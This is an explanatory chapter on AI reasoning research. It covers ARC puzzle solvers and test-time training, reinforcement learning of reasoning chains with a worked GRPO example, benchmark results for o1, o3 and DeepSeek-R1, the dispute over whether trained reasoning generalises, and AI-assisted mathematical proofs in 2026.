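When Sapient's network answers a puzzle, it receives one input grid and a label that identifies the puzzle, but none of the other examples. It has to learn what each label means during training, so the training set includes the examples of the evaluation puzzles, though not their test answers. This is legitimate, because a solver is supposed to learn from the examples, but the network can't handle a puzzle whose label it has never seen. The Tiny Recursive Model uses similar labels, and Jolicoeur-Martineau trained it for about three days on four large processors. In *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* (2025), McGovern trained the model on public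 puzzles first and then fine-tuned it on the contest's puzzles, which is closer to ordinary test-time training.

### Are these systems built for one kind of puzzle?

The objection that Greenblatt did much of the adapting himself applies to these systems too. Their developers knew that an ARC rule usually still makes sense after a rotation or a change of colours, and they built that knowledge into the practice material through transformed copies of the puzzles. This method would not help with most tasks. For example, a sentence written backwards is no longer a sentence. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) observes that many ARC systems rely on heavy use of transformed copies, hand-designed assumptions or custom evaluation procedures. In Akyürek and colleagues' experiment, leaving out the transformed copies reduced the number of solved puzzles by more than half.

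A network's design can also suit one kind of problem and not another. The version of the Tiny Recursive Model that did best on Sudoku had no attention mechanism. It solved none of the mazes and only 29.6 per cent of ARC-AGI-1.

Even the model's small size depends partly on which weights are counted. *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* argues that the figure of 7 million leaves out the labels, each of which is a list of weights that the model has to learn. With 960 puzzles, up to 1,000 transformed copies of each and 512 numbers per label, the labels could contain about 490 million weights.

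The reply is that the designers build in few assumptions, and that simple networks can do a lot with them. *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a plain transformer, with no loop, trained from scratch in 90 minutes on one consumer graphics card. It matched the Tiny Recursive Model on ARC-AGI-1 and scored 7 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. *ARC Is a Vision Problem* (2026) also uses a standard design, and treats each puzzle as turning one image into another.

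| Small models trained from scratch | ARC-AGI-1, public | ARC-AGI-2, public |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CompressARC | 20% | 4% |
| Hierarchical Reasoning Model | 40.3% | 5.0% |
| *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* | 44% | 7% |
| Tiny Recursive Model | 44.6% | 7.8% |
| Simplified Tiny Recursive Model, November 2026 | 50.0% | 8.3% |
| URM, one attempt | 53.8% | 16.0% |

The last two results come from *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026), which notes that URM used twice as many layers and twice as much training. The scores show that a network can learn rules from a few grids without first being trained on internet text. They are much weaker evidence that the method would work outside ARC. Akyürek and colleagues' gains on BIG-Bench Hard are more relevant to that question because they involved no rotations or recolouring, but they were much smaller.

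Results from small models also show how much adaptation matters. N8python reports in *ARC Tiny Transformer checkpoints* that a transformer with 50 million weights solved 9 per cent of the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles when it predicted the answer directly. It solved 47.75 per cent with test-time training and a choice among 128 answers to transformed copies of the puzzle. A network almost nine times as large, but with less training, solved 9.25 per cent without adapting.

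Many of these models train on all the test puzzles at once, which makes it hard to tell how much they learn from each. A person facing a new problem usually can't study 399 similar unsolved ones. *Pretraining and Test-Time Training Budgets Matter for ARC* (2026) uses a stricter procedure, in which a small model adapts to one new puzzle, then returns to its earlier weights before the next.

ARC Prize's analysts concluded that Sapient's model gained little from learning across puzzles, because it still scored 31 per cent, down from 41, when they trained it only on the evaluation puzzles. But there were 400 of those puzzles, all in the same format, so the model could still learn from one puzzle to the next. *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* reports that when the plain transformer was trained on each puzzle separately, its score fell to 20 per cent, the same as CompressARC's, which means that more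 than half of its original score had come from training on other ARC puzzles.

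## September 2024 to 2025: reinforcement learning of long chains of reasoning

Unlike test-time training, which changes a model's weights after a puzzle arrives, reinforcement learning changes them beforehand, in the hope that the model will then handle new problems better with its weights fixed. In October 2024, Kim and Kim recommended three older forms of reinforcement learning for multi-step reasoning. Hierarchical reinforcement learning has one part of a program set subgoals and another carry them out, which turns a long problem into several short ones. Model-based reinforcement learning trains a program to predict what its actions will do, so that it can compare whole sequences of moves before making any. Relational reinforcement learning describes a situation by its objects and how they relate, so that what the program learns about one square resting on another also applies to other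 shapes.

The method that succeeded was simpler than any of these. Developers gave a language model problems with known answers, let it write out its reasoning in any form, and rewarded it when the final answer was right.

### OpenAI's o1

In September 2024, OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* introduced o1, the company's first reasoning model. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a 15-problem exam for strong high-school students, GPT-4o solved 12 per cent of the problems and o1 solved 74 per cent. When o1 tried each problem 64 times and gave its most common answer, it solved 83 per cent. Its accuracy rose with more training and with more time spent on each problem, but each further gain of a few points required several times as much computing.

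OpenAI reported that o1 had learned to correct its own mistakes and to try a different approach when the current one wasn't working. Outsiders could not easily check this because OpenAI published few details of the training and, partly for competitive reasons, showed users only a summary of each chain of thought.

The gain on ARC puzzles was much smaller. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that o1-preview, the early version, scored 18 per cent on the semi-private puzzles. GPT-4o had scored 5 per cent, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had scored 14 per cent in about a fourteenth of the time that o1-preview took. ARC Prize explained the result by saying that o1 had gone from memorising answers to memorising reasoning. It did well on problems it could solve with a practised pattern of reasoning, but ARC puzzles often need a new one.

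### Learning from right and wrong answers

The Chinese company DeepSeek was more open about its method. In January 2025 it released two reasoning models, R1-Zero and R1, and described their training in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) published the account in *Nature* that September as *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*.

For each question, the model writes several attempts. A program compares the final answers with the known one, or runs the code if the task was to write code, and gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. An algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO) then adjusts the weights. Suppose the question is Kahneman's 17 × 24 and the model makes four attempts:

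| Attempt | Working | Answer | Reward | Advantage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 68 | 408 | 1 | +1.73 |
| 2 | 17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 58 | 398 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 3 | 17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 68 | 418 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 4 | None | 412 | 0 | −0.58 |

The advantage in the last column measures how much better an attempt did than the rest of its group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

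Here the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the rewards are, is about 0.43. The successful attempt therefore gets 0.75 / 0.43, or about +1.73, and each of the others gets −0.25 / 0.43, or about −0.58.

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. A language model writes one token at a time (a token is a word or piece of a word), so the probability of a whole attempt is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

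P(attempt) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

The algorithm takes the logarithm of this product, which turns it into a sum. The +1.73 then applies equally to every token in the first attempt, so every step becomes more likely, whether or not it contributed to the success.

The other attempts correct for much of this. Three attempts begin with 17 × 20 = 340, so that step gets 1.73 − 0.58 − 0.58, or about +0.58. The step 17 × 4 = 68 occurs in attempts 1 and 3 and gets about +1.15. The step 17 × 4 = 58 gets −0.58, and so does answering without working. The actual changes also depend on how likely each token already was. Nobody has marked 68 as right or 58 as wrong, or told the model to write out its working; the correct step gains because it leads to the right answer more often.

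The result of any single question can be misleading. In attempt 3, the correct step becomes less probable because of a later addition error. Faulty working can also become more probable if it happens to end in the right answer, which must have happened fairly often in DeepSeek's training. The training material included 22,000 multiple-choice science questions with four to eight options, so a blind guess would be right between 12.5 and 25 per cent of the time. The method relies on these misleading results averaging out over many attempts.

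If all four attempts are right, or all four are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the question. A rare success has a large effect. In DeepSeek's groups of 16, the only right answer gets an advantage of +3.87.

The model therefore has to succeed occasionally before training can improve it. If it has a 1 per cent chance of solving a problem, about 15 per cent of groups of 16 attempts will contain a right answer, but if it has one chance in 10,000, only about one group in 600 will. An agent acting at random in ARCLE, the environment for grid puzzles, also succeeds too rarely to have much to learn from. DeepSeek started from a model already trained on a vast amount of text, including many worked solutions, and *DeepSeek-R1* credits this earlier training with making the model's first attempts plausible enough to learn from.

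The full formula adds two restraints. For a group of G attempts, training tries to increase

J = (1/G) Σᵢ [min(ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aᵢ) − βDᵢ]

ρᵢ is the attempt's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote it. Once a good attempt has become 1 + ε times as likely, making it even more likely brings no further benefit, which prevents one lucky answer from changing the model too much. Dᵢ measures how far the model has moved from a reference copy of itself, and β sets the penalty for moving. DeepSeek replaced the reference copy every 400 steps, so the model could still change a great deal over the full training run.

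An older algorithm, PPO, uses a second network to predict how much reward a partly written answer will earn. That network is usually about as large as the model. The reward is also very hard to predict when the model may reverse its reasoning halfway through. GRPO doesn't need the second network because it compares each attempt with the others.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero and R1

R1-Zero started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which had only been pre-trained. DeepSeek gave it no examples of good reasoning. Instead, DeepSeek prompted it to write its reasoning before its answer, and used fixed rules to reward it for correct answers and for keeping to this format. Each training step used 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, so the 10,400 steps came to about 5.3 million attempts.

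During training, R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent, well above the average human contestant's. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised the score to 86.7 per cent. On a broader collection of mathematics problems, its accuracy on the hardest of five levels rose from about 55 to 90 per cent. Its accuracy on the three easiest levels reached 90 to 95 per cent early in training and stayed there.

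Its answers also grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands. Part of this growth came from a higher length limit. At step 8,200 the researchers doubled the maximum from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and *DeepSeek-R1* reports a marked jump in both length and accuracy at that point, though Guo and colleagues attribute the growth entirely to the model's own adaptation. The rewards didn't favour long answers as such, but longer working became more common because it more often ended in a right answer.

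DeepSeek looked for signs of self-checking by counting how often R1-Zero used ten words, including "wait", "mistake" and "verify". Their use rose five- to sevenfold during training. "Wait" was almost absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more frequent after step 8,000. In one attempt at a problem, R1-Zero squared an equation twice and got an unwieldy fourth-degree expression. It then wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and went back over its work from the beginning.

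This is suggestive, but longer answers would contain more of these words even if the model checked itself no more often per page. The biggest rise in "wait" also came at about the time the researchers raised the length limit. A model can also write "wait" without finding a mistake. A better measure would be how often the model had, by the end of its answer, corrected an error that came before the word.

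R1-Zero's output was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese, so DeepSeek built R1 in several stages. It first trained the base model on thousands of readable, conversational solutions, then applied reinforcement learning. Next, it trained the model on about 800,000 selected answers and applied more reinforcement learning, this time also rewarding helpfulness and harmlessness. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), the last stages came in this order because early reasoning skills were fragile and needed rewards based on strict rules until they were well established.

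| | R1-Zero | R1 after the readable examples and first tuning | Final R1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIME 2024 | 77.9% | 59.0% | 79.8% |
| Chinese mathematics olympiad, 2024 | 88.1% | 58.0% | 78.8% |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA) | 75.8% | 66.1% | 71.5% |
| Following instructions (IF-Eval) | 46.6% | 71.7% | 83.3% |

The extra stages made R1 much more useful as an assistant but barely improved its mathematics. Training on the readable examples seems to have made its reasoning worse for a while. DeepSeek also warned against reading too much into R1's humanlike style. R1 learned to write "I" from examples that people and another model had rewritten in that style because users found it more engaging.

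DeepSeek said this training cost $294,000, excluding the base model. *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (Gibney, 2025) reports that other researchers then began trying to extend the method beyond mathematics and coding. The method suits those fields because a program can check the answers. DeepSeek had left out even mathematical proofs because it was hard to tell whether they were correct. AlphaProof could train on proofs only because Lean checked them.

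### o3 and the ARC puzzles

In December 2024, OpenAI had ARC Prize test a preview of its next reasoning model, o3. The table compares the preview with other reasoning models on the semi-private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, using figures from ARC Prize's *An Analysis of DeepSeek's R1-Zero and R1* (2025).

| Model | Score | Tokens per puzzle | Cost per puzzle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R1-Zero | 14% | 11,000 | $0.11 |
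| R1 | 15.8% | 6,000 | $0.06 |
| o1, low setting | 20.5% | 7,000 | $0.43 |
| o1, high setting | 35% | 22,000 | $1.31 |
| o3-preview, 6 samples | 75.7% | 335,000 | $20 |
| o3-preview, 1,024 samples | 87.5% | 57 million | $3,400 |

o3-preview scored 75.7 per cent within the leaderboard's total limit of $10,000. Its score of 87.5 per cent took about 172 times as much computing and far exceeded the limit. ARC Prize later raised its cost estimates to $26 per puzzle for the first result and $4,560 for the second, compared with the roughly $5 it had paid people. On the public evaluation puzzles, o3-preview scored 82.8 per cent with the smaller budget, well above the human average of 60.2 per cent.

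The totals work out to about 56,000 tokens per sample in both settings, so the system used the larger budget for more attempts at each puzzle, not longer ones. ARC Prize's post gives the number of samples but not the method for choosing the final answers from them.

OpenAI had trained o3-preview on 75 per cent of the 400 public training puzzles. The puzzles are meant for that purpose, but practising on them teaches a model the format and the usual kinds of rule. ARC Prize could not test a version without this training, so it could not tell how much the training had helped.

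OpenAI released a different version of o3 in April 2025. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that it scored 41 per cent at the low setting and 53 per cent at medium. OpenAI said it hadn't trained this version directly on ARC. It had also tuned the model for chat and allowed it less computing, so the drop from 75.7 per cent can't be attributed only to the lack of ARC training. At the high setting, o3 returned answers to only 37 of the 100 puzzles. It got 82 per cent of those right, but they were probably the easier ones, because o3 was more often wrong on puzzles that took it longer.

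Even without direct training on ARC, the released model scored about ten times as high as GPT-4o. It had probably still been exposed to ARC indirectly, since the public puzzles are all over the internet. ARC Prize (2025) later found evidence of such exposure in Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, which referred to the numbers 3 and 6 in a grid as green and magenta. These are the correct ARC colours, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor its colours.

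### Chollet's interpretation

Chollet had long argued that language models could apply memorised programs but could not put together new ones. He used "program" to mean any procedure a model has learned from text, such as a way of sorting a list or rhyming a couplet. He thought GPT-4o retrieved the stored program that best matched a prompt and ran it, so it would have no match for an ARC puzzle that needed two familiar programs in a new combination.

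In ARC Prize's post on the December results, he wrote that o3 had overcome this limitation. He suggested that it searched through many possible chains of thought, with a second model judging which were promising, much as DeepMind's AlphaZero examines possible moves in chess. Each chain is a program in ordinary language, which the model writes and then carries out. For the puzzle in which a shape's colour depends on its size, the program might be to find the shapes, count the cells in each, and paint the two-cell shapes green.

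He saw two drawbacks in o3's approach compared with the program synthesis he had previously recommended. A computer cannot run a program written in English, so a model has to judge whether the program works, and it may judge badly on unfamiliar tasks. He also believed that o3 depended on chains of thought labelled by human experts. R1-Zero weakened the second objection a month later by learning to reason only from whether its answers were right, at least in fields where a program can check them.

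Chollet acknowledged that the search was a guess. Interconnects' *OpenAI's o1 using "search" was a PSYOP* argues that o1's published results do not require search. If a model answers each question many times, some answers will be longer than others. Grouping the answers by how much computing they used and plotting each group's accuracy can produce a curve like OpenAI's, in which accuracy rises with computing.

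R1-Zero supports this simpler account. It writes one chain from beginning to end, and if an approach fails, it writes that it failed and tries another. The 56,000 tokens per sample in o3-preview's results would also fit within the 65,536-token limit that DeepSeek set for a single R1-Zero chain. So o3-preview may have explored different solutions within each chain, then compared the answers of several chains, without a second model directing the exploration. Chollet's description of the chains as programs does not depend on how the model finds them.

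ARC Prize went further in January 2025, calling o3 "the first practical, general implementation of a computer adapting to novel unseen problems". That claim is defensible only if the stress is on "general", because MindsAI's test-time training and DeepMind's AdA had already adapted to new rules. Those systems were built for one kind of task, whereas o3 was also good at mathematics and programming. The rise from 5 to 75.7 per cent in one year is unprecedented among OpenAI's general-purpose models, even allowing for the practice puzzles.

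Chollet did not think that o3 was AGI. It still failed some puzzles that people find easy, and he expected it to score below 30 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 even with a large budget. The released version scored far below that figure.

### System 2, or many steps of System 1?

R1 and o3 work through many steps before answering, so they do System 2 reasoning in the behavioural sense. But they have no separate mechanism for it. They produce each token of a long chain with the same kind of pass through the network's layers that they would use to complete "bread and…", so one could call a chain of thought thousands of System 1 steps in a row.

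The same may be true of people. In Kahneman's multiplication, 4 × 7 = 28 comes to mind without effort, and the effort goes into choosing the steps, keeping track of them and noticing mistakes. If that is what System 2 adds, it is useful to ask whether a model's later steps control and correct the earlier ones or merely continue the text plausibly.

An experimenter could test this by stopping a model halfway through a correct solution, changing 68 to 58, and letting it carry on. A model that only continues the text will add 340 and 58 and answer 398. One that checks its work will sometimes go back and fix the mistake. As a control, the experimenter could reword a step without changing its content, to see whether any interference makes the model start again. Repeating the test on longer and longer problems would show whether the repairs keep up with the errors. If they do, accuracy should level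 off as problems get longer instead of falling towards zero.

The length of a chain is a poor substitute for such a test. R1 writes more on harder problems, as a person would, but it also writes too much on easy ones. ARC Prize describes one puzzle that Gemini 3 Deep Think solved with 138,000 tokens of reasoning and Gemini 3 Pro solved with 96, so at least Gemini 3 Pro did not need the extra reasoning.

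Correcting one's own steps is also different from adapting to a new kind of task, and these models' results suggest that training can improve one much more than the other. R1-Zero solved 77.9 per cent of the AIME problems but only 14 per cent of the ARC puzzles. The 2024 contest winners, by contrast, scored high on ARC with models that adapted their weights and wrote no chain of thought. The comparison is somewhat unfair to R1-Zero, which had trained on competition mathematics but not on coloured grids. But *DeepSeek-R1* also reports that worked examples in the prompt consistently made R1 perform worse, and worked examples are almost all that a solver has to learn from in an ARC puzzle.

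## 2025 and 2026: the dispute over whether trained reasoning is general

R1-Zero's results did not show whether reinforcement learning had taught it to reason in general or only to solve the kinds of problem it had practised. In June 2025 a team at Apple, some of whom had worked on *GSM-Symbolic*, tried to find out with puzzles that they could make longer without changing the rules.

### The Tower of Hanoi

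In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as a spare. Only one disk can move at a time, and a larger disk cannot sit on a smaller one. To move *n* disks, the player moves the top *n* − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest, and then moves the others on top of it. Each extra disk doubles the number of moves and adds one, so *n* disks take 2ⁿ − 1 moves, or 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten.

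Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, gave this and three similar puzzles to reasoning models, which had to list every move without running code. Accuracy was high on small puzzles but fell to almost zero on larger ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five disks but began to fail at about eight. The models wrote longer chains of thought as the puzzles grew, then shorter ones near the point where accuracy collapsed, even though they were well within their length limits. Putting the solution method in the prompt made no real difference. The paper concluded that the models had not developed general problem-solving abilities.

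Lawsen (2025) found a clear mistake in one of the other puzzles and described it in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by Claude Opus. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents share a boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless the actor's own agent is also there. With six or more pairs and a boat that holds three people, the puzzle has no solution, yet the Apple team had marked the models wrong for not finding one. The team later removed those cases and pointed out that most models had already failed with three pairs.

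Lawsen also argued that the models ran out of tokens. At about ten tokens per move, 13 disks need some 82,000, more than the limit of 64,000, but eight disks need only about 2,550. Lawsen acknowledged that the models failed well before the limit and suggested that they stopped early to keep their answers short, since one wrote "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". Stopping early can't explain wrong moves, though, and in the eight-disk puzzles the first wrong move typically came around move 40.

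In a small number of trials, Lawsen asked several models for a short program that would solve the 15-disk puzzle, and they nearly always wrote a correct one. They evidently knew the method, though they could have recited the program, since it is a standard textbook exercise.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, so no single answer was long. The model still had trouble at around eight disks. It also wrote less per request on the puzzles it couldn't solve, so the length of the required answer probably wasn't the main reason its reasoning chains got shorter.

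On solvable River Crossing puzzles, the same model got as many as 100 pairs across in a boat that holds four. This takes little thought, because one pair can stay in the boat and ferry the others over one pair at a time, in 197 crossings. The hardest cases had only four or five pairs and a boat that holds three, so the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty.

### Knowing a method and carrying it out

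If models fail even when told the method, the problem may be in carrying it out. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested execution separately. They gave models a list of common words, each with a number from −99 to 99, then named words one at a time and asked for the running total. Nearly every model got the first step right. But when the models answered without reasoning, even the best of the smaller models, with 32 billion weights, made a mistake within 15 steps in more than half of its runs.

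Their accuracy on each step also fell as the task went on, partly because of their own earlier mistakes. When the researchers planted wrong totals in the record of a model's previous answers, the model made more new mistakes. A model trained to continue text plausibly will tend to continue an error-filled text with more errors. Making the models larger did not fix this, but the reasoning versions of the Qwen3 models were unaffected by the planted errors.

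This is close to the test of changing 68 to 58 in the middle of a multiplication, but it doesn't show that the models can correct such a change. Sinha and colleagues counted a step as right if the model added the new number correctly to whatever total it had, so the models didn't have to find earlier errors. The Qwen3 models' chains of thought never referred back to earlier answers.

Small gains in accuracy make a large difference to how far a model can get. When errors compound, the length of task it can finish half the time is about ln 0.5 / ln *p* steps, where *p* is its accuracy per step: 69 steps at 99 per cent and 693 at 99.9. Sinha and colleagues also measured how many numbers a model could add up in one answer while still being right at least 80 per cent of the time:

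| Model | Steps in one answer |
| --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V3, without reasoning | 6 at most |
| DeepSeek-R1 | over 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 |
| Grok 4 | 384 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 |
| GPT-5 | 2,176 |

Numbers can be added in any order, so this task is easier to get right than the Tower of Hanoi, where every move depends on the one before. However, *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that also solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. The system assigned each move to a separate model call and used voting to choose the move.

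Voting works if the errors are random. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) found that they are not random in Checkers Jumping, another of Apple's puzzles, where a row of red checkers and a row of blue ones have to change places. With 15 checkers on each side, this takes 255 moves, as many as the Tower of Hanoi with eight disks. GPT-5.2 made hardly any errors on most of the moves, but it was wrong more than half the time on a few, so voting selected the wrong move.

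With voting, GPT-5.2 always solved the puzzle with 14 checkers a side, solved the 16-checker puzzle in 96 per cent of runs, and never solved the 15-checker one. When the software made it plan eight moves ahead wherever the votes disagreed, it solved the 15-checker puzzle every time. Other models had trouble with different positions. GPT-5.2 had a few specific weaknesses, and looking ahead was enough to overcome them. A general inability to reason or a small, constant error rate would be unlikely to produce these results.

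### Does reinforcement learning add solutions?

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) raised a different doubt, that reinforcement learning may only make a model more likely to give right answers it could already find.

They used a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, then

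pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model with a 2 per cent chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 99.4 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts.

Yue and colleagues compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and questions about images. With one attempt per problem, the trained models did better. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the original models caught up and overtook them. On one mathematics test, an original model with 32 billion weights was about nine points ahead at 128 attempts. An example with two problems and invented numbers shows how this can happen:

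| | Chance on problem A | Chance on problem B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 0.20 | 0.02 | 11% | 99.7% |
| After training | 0.90 | 0 | 45% | 50% |

The model stops solving problem B because 72 per cent of groups of 16 attempts will contain no right answer to learn from, while training on other problems keeps changing the model's behaviour. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) points out that problems like B are the ones where making many attempts is worthwhile.

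Yue and colleagues read one original model's solutions to the hardest school problems it had solved. For 24 of the 25 problems, at least one solution used valid reasoning rather than a guess. The researchers concluded that reinforcement learning, as developers then used it, did not produce new kinds of reasoning, but that training on a stronger model's answers did.

For most users, though, raising the success rate from 2 to 90 per cent would be nearly everything they want. Someone who can't recognise the right answer has little use for a model that finds it once in 50 attempts.

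The distinction between likelier solutions and new ones also blurs on long problems, because a model can begin to solve a problem that was practically out of reach just by becoming more likely to take steps it could already take. Suppose a solution takes 20 steps and a model gets each step right half the time. It will succeed about once in a million attempts, so 256 attempts will almost certainly fail. If training raises its accuracy to 95 per cent per step, it will succeed on 36 per cent of attempts.

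Shojaee and colleagues' results, which people usually cite against reasoning models, give some support to this. On puzzles of medium difficulty, reasoning models had a higher pass@k than their ordinary counterparts with the same total number of tokens. (Reinforcement learning was not the only difference between them, since R1, for one, had also trained on selected solutions.)

### Longer training and new combinations

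In their 2025 paper on ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning), Liu and colleagues argued that training for longer on more varied tasks does extend what a model can solve. According to *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026), Liu and colleagues found that the trained model stayed ahead of the original. NVIDIA's report *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes training of this kind on 136,000 problems, including nearly a hundred types of logic puzzle. The trained model improved by 54.8 per cent on the puzzles and 14.7 per cent on mathematics, but these scores are for single attempts, so they aren't evidence against Yue and colleagues' claim.

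*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracks problems that the original model failed 256 times in a row. During ordinary reinforcement learning, a fair number of these became solvable, but the model stopped solving more and more of the problems it could solve before. The total number of solvable problems can therefore fall even while the model gains new solutions. Some of the gains may be less new than they look, because a model with a 0.2 per cent chance of solving a problem on each attempt will fail 256 times in a row about 60 per cent of the time.

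*RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* reduces this uncertainty by using a small artificial world in which the researchers know everything the model saw in pre-training. Reinforcement learning enabled the model to solve new problems that the pre-trained version rarely solved, even with far more attempts.

The new solutions may come from combining old skills. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, studied this with functions that transform strings of letters. For example, *g* might move the first letter of a word to the end and *f* might reverse the word, so *g* turns "cart" into "artc" and *f* turns that into "ctra". They found that reinforcement learning can teach a model that knows the separate functions to apply one to the result of another, which they count as a new skill. SCAN tested the same ability with "jump twice".

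Other experiments have had less success. In *OMEGA* (2025), models practised pairs of mathematical skills separately and often got more than 69 per cent right on each, but they almost always failed on problems that needed both. *Select and Improve* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on chains of three to five sub-problems worked well if the model had already seen examples with two. Without those examples it did not help at all, even though the model could solve the sub-problems individually.

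The most likely explanation is that some models never produced a correct combination, so reinforcement learning had no successes to reinforce. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) used chains of four string functions, which a model will rarely get right by chance. Reinforcement learning alone left accuracy below 3 per cent. Initial training on worked combinations brought accuracy to about 40 per cent, and reinforcement learning then raised it to about 50 per cent with half as much training.

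There may also be a limit to how new a skill training can produce. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), models wrote programs that simulate moving objects. After reinforcement learning, they got 60 to 70 per cent right on unseen combinations of familiar features, such as a box that both rotates and moves. They stayed near zero on kinds of motion that called for a different approach.

### Reasoning within what a model knows

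In *ARC Prize 2025*, the organisers of the ARC contest accept that the new models can reason. They credit them with "non-zero fluid intelligence" and call long chains of thought an advance comparable to the transformer. But they argue that the models reason well only about subjects they already know a lot about, and that human reasoning is not tied to knowledge in the same way. They think AI can reliably automate a field if the training text covers it well and the answers can be checked.

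The organisers also began to doubt that hidden puzzles gave enough protection, because of Gemini 3 Deep Think's unprompted use of the ARC colours. A model can't have memorised the hidden puzzles, but practice on the public ones will raise its score if the two sets are similar enough. The organisers could not tell how large the effect was or whether any developer had intended it.

If a model's reasoning depends on its knowledge, as they claim, it should solve new problems in familiar subjects but struggle in unfamiliar ones. A lawyer, similarly, can build an original argument in the law she practises but not under foreign statutes she has never read. A model that can't reason should fail even in familiar subjects whenever the solution is missing from its training text.

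The lawyer could read the statutes, so the organisers are comparing how quickly people and models can learn. In Kim and Kim's terms, this is a criticism of the models' generality and adaptation, not of their multi-step reasoning.

Shojaee and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for an odd result. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make about 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi but failed a River Crossing puzzle solvable in 11. They suspect that the web contains fewer examples of River Crossing.

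### The proofs of autumn 2026

Mathematics meets both of the organisers' conditions, since its literature is vast and Lean can check proofs. In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that the time needed to solve 3-SAT, a logic problem, grows exponentially with the problem's size. The refutation came with a Lean proof, and Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic reports in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm for the company's own refutation without human input.

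In November, the startup Physical Superintelligence used another unreleased Anthropic model to prove the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which limits the advantage of quantum computers on most random inputs. Scott Aaronson writes in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) that experts have gone through the proof and understood it.

Later that month, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked with Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how regularly the prime numbers are distributed. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that he guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and that he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

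*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes the result as 17 million lines of Lean, which independent mathematicians verified with several proof-checking programs. Nobody has a readable version. Alpöge tried to produce one, but it passed 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop" (Romero, 2026, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*).

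These results are much better evidence of reasoning than a program for the Tower of Hanoi, because no model could have recited a proof that nobody had written. They refute the claim that language models can only reproduce patterns of reasoning from their training, unless "pattern" includes everything mathematicians do. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis and the Aaronson–Ambainis proof are particularly convincing, since people could follow the ideas in both and simplify those in the first.

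The Riemann proof also shows that errors need not limit the length of a derivation. If each of its 17 million lines had independently had a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong, and nothing had checked them, the chance of a flawless proof would have been about one in 24 million. Lean avoids this problem by rejecting invalid steps. But a finished proof contains only the steps that passed, so its length can't be used to measure how often Claude was wrong.

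Lean also doesn't check whether the theorem it has verified is the one people care about. On the day of the announcement, Yates (2026) noted in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* that experts would have to confirm that the theorem was the right one. The next day, two organisations that support Lean endorsed the proof of the classical conjecture.

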